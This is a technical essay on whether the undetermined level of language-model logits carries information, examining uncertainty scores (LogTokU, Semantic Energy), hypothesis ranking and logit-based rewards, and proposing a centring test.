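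| Do the attributed parts add up to the network's own output? | Raw logit | The mean logit or the log-normaliser |

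## Methods that treat the raw logit level as meaningful

A language model's predicted probabilities do not determine the level of its logits, but a trained model still has a definite level in every context. If that level varies with the context, it could carry information that the softmax discards, such as how well the training data covered a question. Several recent methods rely on this idea and use raw logits to detect wrong answers, rank scientific hypotheses and reward a model during training.

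To see what such a method might gain, split a raw logit into two parts:

z_i = (z_i − mean(z)) + mean(z)

A raw logit is the sum of the centred logit and the mean logit over the vocabulary. The predicted probabilities determine the centred logit but not the mean. If a score based on raw logits predicts errors, either part could be responsible.

### Logits as evidence

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that logits can distinguish a model that knows many correct answers from one that knows none, although both can have a low top probability. When they asked LLaMA-2 to name a president, the most probable name had a probability of only 0.377 because the model knew many correct answers. They reason that suitable tokens gain higher logits as training goes on. A model that has seen a question 3 times, with three different answers, should therefore have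 lower logits than one that has seen it 3,000 times, even though the two may give the same probabilities.

Their method, LogTokU, takes the K largest logits at a position, α_1 to α_K, and uses them as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. It then computes two kinds of uncertainty:

AU = −Σ_k (α_k / α_0) (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1))

EU = K / Σ_k (α_k + 1)

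Here α_0 is the sum of the K logits and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when several tokens have similar logits. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is meant to measure the model's lack of knowledge. The reliability of a token is 1 / (AU × EU), and the reliability of a response is the average over its least reliable tokens.

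Ma, Chen and colleagues tested the score on the TruthfulQA question set, judging correctness by automatically comparing responses with reference answers. They report the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct response above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. Semantic entropy, one of the baselines, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups.

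| Model | Probability | Entropy | Semantic entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 61.4% | 64.3% | 49.2% | 71.8% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 53.7% | 79.8% |
| LLaMA2 70B | 66.4% | 69.1% | 49.5% | 71.8% |
| LLaMA3 3B | 66.7% | 68.6% | 57.3% | 71.0% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 64.8% | 66.5% | 54.0% | 73.6% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 61.2% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 69.7% |

In a second test, models labelled the emotions in tweets and could offer a second label at the risk of losing a point. Using EU to decide when to offer the second label beat the best alternative by 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points.

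Adding a constant c to every logit changes EU from 1 / (ᾱ + 1) to 1 / (ᾱ + 1 + c), where ᾱ is the mean of the K largest logits. AU changes too, because a large constant brings the ratios between the parameters closer to 1. Ma, Chen and colleagues themselves point out that the logits (20, 18) and (30, 28) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Yet EU is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second, and the reliability rises from 29.5 to 43.9. With a threshold of 0.04 on EU, the first prediction would count as uncertain and the second as confident.

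*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) classifies LogTokU as a method based on the token distribution, but any function of the distribution alone would give both pairs the same score. LogTokU would also fail completely on a model that satisfied z-loss perfectly, because all of the model's logits would be negative and Dirichlet parameters must be positive.

Ma, Chen and colleagues reply that training constrains the level. They rewrite the cross-entropy loss as the loss from evidential deep learning, a method that trains classifiers to output evidence for each class, plus a remainder that they call a "logits constrainer". The algebra is correct, but when every logit shifts by the same amount, the changes in the two parts cancel exactly. If the first token is correct, the evidential loss is 0.644 for logits (20, 18) and 0.660 for (30, 28), while the remainder is −0.517 and −0.533, so the total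 is 0.127 in both cases. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't constrain the level. Initialisation, the optimiser and weight decay do, but the resulting level need not track what the model knows.

The intuition behind LogTokU may still be sound, because centred logits can express it. Suppose three tokens have equal logits and 50,000 others have logits 20 lower. Each of the three has a probability of about 0.333. If further training lowers the other logits to 30 below the top three, the three probabilities hardly change, but their centred logits rise from about 20 to about 30. This rise can be computed from the predicted probabilities, because it reflects how improbable the other tokens have become. Some of LogTokU's accuracy may come from such differences in centred logits.

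### Raw logits as energy

Semantic entropy has a blind spot when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. All the samples then fall into one group and the entropy is zero, which suggests a reliable answer. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, report that nearly half of such unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets. They borrow from physics, where low energy means stability, and define a token's energy as its negative raw logit. If m of n sampled responses share a meaning, the uncertainty of that group is

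U = −(1/n) Σ_i L_i

where the sum covers the m responses and L_i is the average logit of the tokens in response i.

They compared U with semantic entropy on CSQA, a set of Chinese factual questions, and TriviaQA, a set of English ones. Here are the AUROCs:

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, unanimous answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 71.6% | 76.1% | 66.7% |
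| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6% | 74.8% | 62.1% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 77.4% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 75.1% | 81.0% | 65.8% |

On unanimous answers, semantic entropy scores 50% by construction, so any informative score would beat it. Ma, Pan and colleagues used no other baseline, although the obvious choice, the average log-probability of the responses, also varies between unanimous answers.

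Adding the same constant c to every logit in every context lowers U by (m/n)c. This doesn't change the ranking of unanimous answers, but it changes U more for large groups than for small ones. Suppose all five responses to question A agree and have an average logit of 20, while three of five responses to question B agree and have an average logit of 30. Then U is −20 for A and −18 for B, so A looks more reliable. If we subtract 15 from every logit, U becomes −5 for A and −9 for B, so B looks more reliable. When the logits are negative, agreement between responses counts against an answer. If the constant varies with the context, the ranking of unanimous answers can also change.

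The derivation avoids this problem by assuming that the normaliser over all possible next tokens in the real world, including those outside the model's vocabulary, is the same at every position. Ma, Pan and colleagues concede in their conclusion that logits are not strictly energies, because cross-entropy doesn't fix what they call the scale of the logits. They attribute the energy-like behaviour to initialisation and regularisation.

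### Comparing raw logits with log-probabilities

Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, compared raw logits and log-probabilities directly. They gave seven open models the background and research question from each of 1,323 scientific papers, then used the models to score the paper's actual hypothesis and 15 incorrect alternatives. They scored each candidate once by the average log-probability of its tokens and once by the average raw logit.

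Across both scores and all seven models, the correct hypothesis ranked first 33.0% of the time. Guessing would give about 6%, and GPT-5 ranked it first 16.6% of the time when asked to rank the candidates. The best result, 53.1%, came from raw logits in a one-billion-parameter model, though the researchers chose it afterwards from 14 combinations of score and model. Raw logits helped substantially for some models and failed for others, and Rajwal and colleagues call the reason an open question.

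The two scores differ by the average log-normaliser, which Rajwal and colleagues describe as the model's "total confidence mass". But because of shift invariance, two models with identical predictions can have different log-normalisers, so the log-normaliser cannot measure confidence in general. The candidates all follow the same prompt, but from the second token onwards each has its own contexts, and each context has its own constant added to the logits. These constants depend on how the model was trained, so they could help in one model and hurt in another.

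The comparison between raw logits and log-probabilities doesn't settle whether the level itself was useful. The predicted probabilities determine how far the log-normaliser is above the mean logit, so raw logits could do better even if the free constant contributed nothing.

### Why an undetermined quantity can predict errors

In a model without output biases, the mean logit over the vocabulary is μ · h, a linear function of the hidden state h, where μ is the mean output embedding. Hidden states contain much information about the context, and researchers often train linear classifiers on them to detect false answers. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) uses a similar classifier as a baseline for detecting hallucinations, along with the mean, maximum and minimum raw logits of the answer's tokens. The mean logit over the vocabulary works like a classifier whose direction, μ, is a by-product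 of training. If unfamiliar questions happen to produce hidden states that point less along μ, their logits will be lower, and a low raw logit will be a useful warning sign in that checkpoint.

Subtracting μ from every row of the unembedding matrix makes the mean logit zero for every input, which removes the warning sign from the logits. A classifier trained on h would work equally well in the original and modified models. Subtracting 2μ instead reverses the sign of the mean logit, so unfamiliar questions would now raise it. Neither change affects the model's predictions, so the signal depends on the parameterisation.

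The arbitrary level of the logits may not matter to someone who uses a single checkpoint. They can choose a threshold on labelled examples, and the score is useful for that checkpoint if it catches errors. But the threshold could fail if they change the software or the model. For example, the older TransformerLens interface centres the unembedding matrix when it loads a model, and compressing the model by the method of Kadav and colleagues also shifts the mean logit.

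In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted LogTokU to detect errors in models that return only text. They trained a small proxy model to imitate such a model's responses, ran the proxy on each new response and applied LogTokU's formulas to the proxy's logits. They report an average AUROC improvement of 18.2% over the strongest baselines for this setting. The proxy learned only from text, so it could not have acquired the larger model's additive constants. Any information its logits carry about the larger model's errors must come from the differences between those logits or from the proxy's own logit level.

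### The centring test

Researchers could measure how much each method depends on the logit level by taking responses with known correctness, subtracting the mean logit from every logit at each position, recomputing the score and comparing its AUROC with the original. They could reuse existing responses because centring leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a soft-capped model, the subtraction has to come after the cap.

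If centring the logits leaves the AUROC unchanged, the score's predictive power comes from logit differences, and the centred version is preferable because it gives the same result in every twin. If the AUROC falls, the mean logit was contributing in that checkpoint, and if it rises, the mean logit was adding noise. Scoring the responses by the mean logit alone would show directly whether it predicts errors, and repeating this across checkpoints would show whether it does so consistently.

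The Semantic Energy formula divides by all n samples, so centring the logits also changes how much a group's size counts. Restricting the test to cases where all n samples agree avoids this.

Nobody appears to have published this test for LogTokU, Semantic Energy or their successors. Without it, the reported gains show that some function of the logits predicts errors, but not that the information comes from the part the softmax discards.

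### Logits as action values

Reinforcement learning trains a language model to produce text that earns high rewards, which often come from a second model trained on human preferences. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, instead calculate the reward from a language model's own logits. They treat the text so far as a state s and the next token a as an action that leads to the state s′, which is s with a appended. They interpret the logit z_a(s) as the value of choosing a, including all future rewards, and the log-normaliser in s′ as the value of reaching s′. The difference is the reward for the token itself. With a temperature of 1,

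r(s, a) = z_a(s) − LSE(z(s′))

= log p(a | s) + LSE(z(s)) − LSE(z(s′))

If we add c(s) to every logit in each state s, the reward changes by c(s) − c(s′), where s′ is the next state. This is a difference of potentials, which are quantities that depend only on the state. Suppose c is 0 before the first token, 5 after it and 0 after the second. The first token's reward then falls by 5 and the second's rises by 5. Anyone using these rewards to find the step where an argument went wrong could therefore get different answers from two models with identical token probabilities.

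The intermediate terms cancel when rewards are summed over a complete response. Li and colleagues fix the value of the final state by convention, so the total reward is the log-probability of the response plus the log-normaliser of the prompt. A shift changes this total by c(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. A 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues guarantees that such changes leave the best policy the same. The shift also preserves the ranking of responses to a single prompt, but it can change how total rewards compare between prompts.

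Li and colleagues prove that the logits solve an optimisation problem for recovering rewards from examples of expert behaviour, and conclude that the logits are "not just arbitrary scores". But the problem depends on the logits only through the softmax, so shifted logits solve it equally well. Their error bound is unaffected by this ambiguity because it covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) likewise notes that a reward recovered from demonstrations in this way is unique only up to a difference of potentials.

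On RM-Bench, where a reward model picks the better of two responses, the method reached an average accuracy of 70.2% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The best of three prompting methods using the same model reached 64.6%, and the best of four specially trained reward models reached 70.1%. Because the method adds up the rewards for each response to the same prompt, ranking the responses by log-probability alone would give the same result. The accuracy is therefore not evidence that the raw logit level matters.

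The same holds for their training experiment, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. The total reward favours the responses to which the original model already assigned the highest probability, whatever its constants.

*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this reward and multiplies the value of the next state by a discount factor γ. A shift then changes each reward by c(s) − γc(s′), which still preserves the best policy if future rewards have the same discount. It also adds a term that contains the state values with the opposite sign, so they cancel and leave only log-probabilities and KL divergences. The final reward therefore doesn't depend on the free constants.

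But another part of the training objective does depend on the constants, because it penalises squared differences between the model's raw logits and a set of target logits. If the model matched the target probabilities but its logits were all 2 higher than the targets, the penalty would still push them down. Centring both sets of logits first, as Nielsen and colleagues did for their student models, would prevent this.

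### A measure built on log-probability ratios

Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, designed a measure to avoid the free constant from the start. It applies to diffusion language models, which begin with masked text and can fill in the missing tokens in any order. Ideally, the order would not affect how probable a given result is. For two masked positions with candidate tokens a and b, Kim compares the two orders by

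C = log q(a) + log q(b | a) − log q(b) − log q(a | b)

where q is the model's probability given the visible text, and the bar means that the model has already filled in the other token. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and then "France" 0.9, but in the other order gives "France" 0.4 and then "Paris" 0.9. The pair has a probability of 0.45 in one order and 0.36 in the other, so C = log(0.45/0.36) = 0.223. If C is zero for every pair of tokens, the order makes no difference at these two positions. Averaged over pairs that the model generates in the first order, C equals the KL divergence between the two orders.

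Kim has not yet tested on a broad range of models whether C predicts failures better than simpler measures such as entropy. But the definition of C holds for any parameterisation. Its four terms come from four separate predictions, each with its own free constant. If C used raw logits instead of log-probabilities, shifting the logits by these constants would change C by c_1 + c_2 − c_3 − c_4, which need not be zero. A model whose predictions were the same in either order could then appear to depend on the order. Kim gives this as the reason for using log-probabilities.
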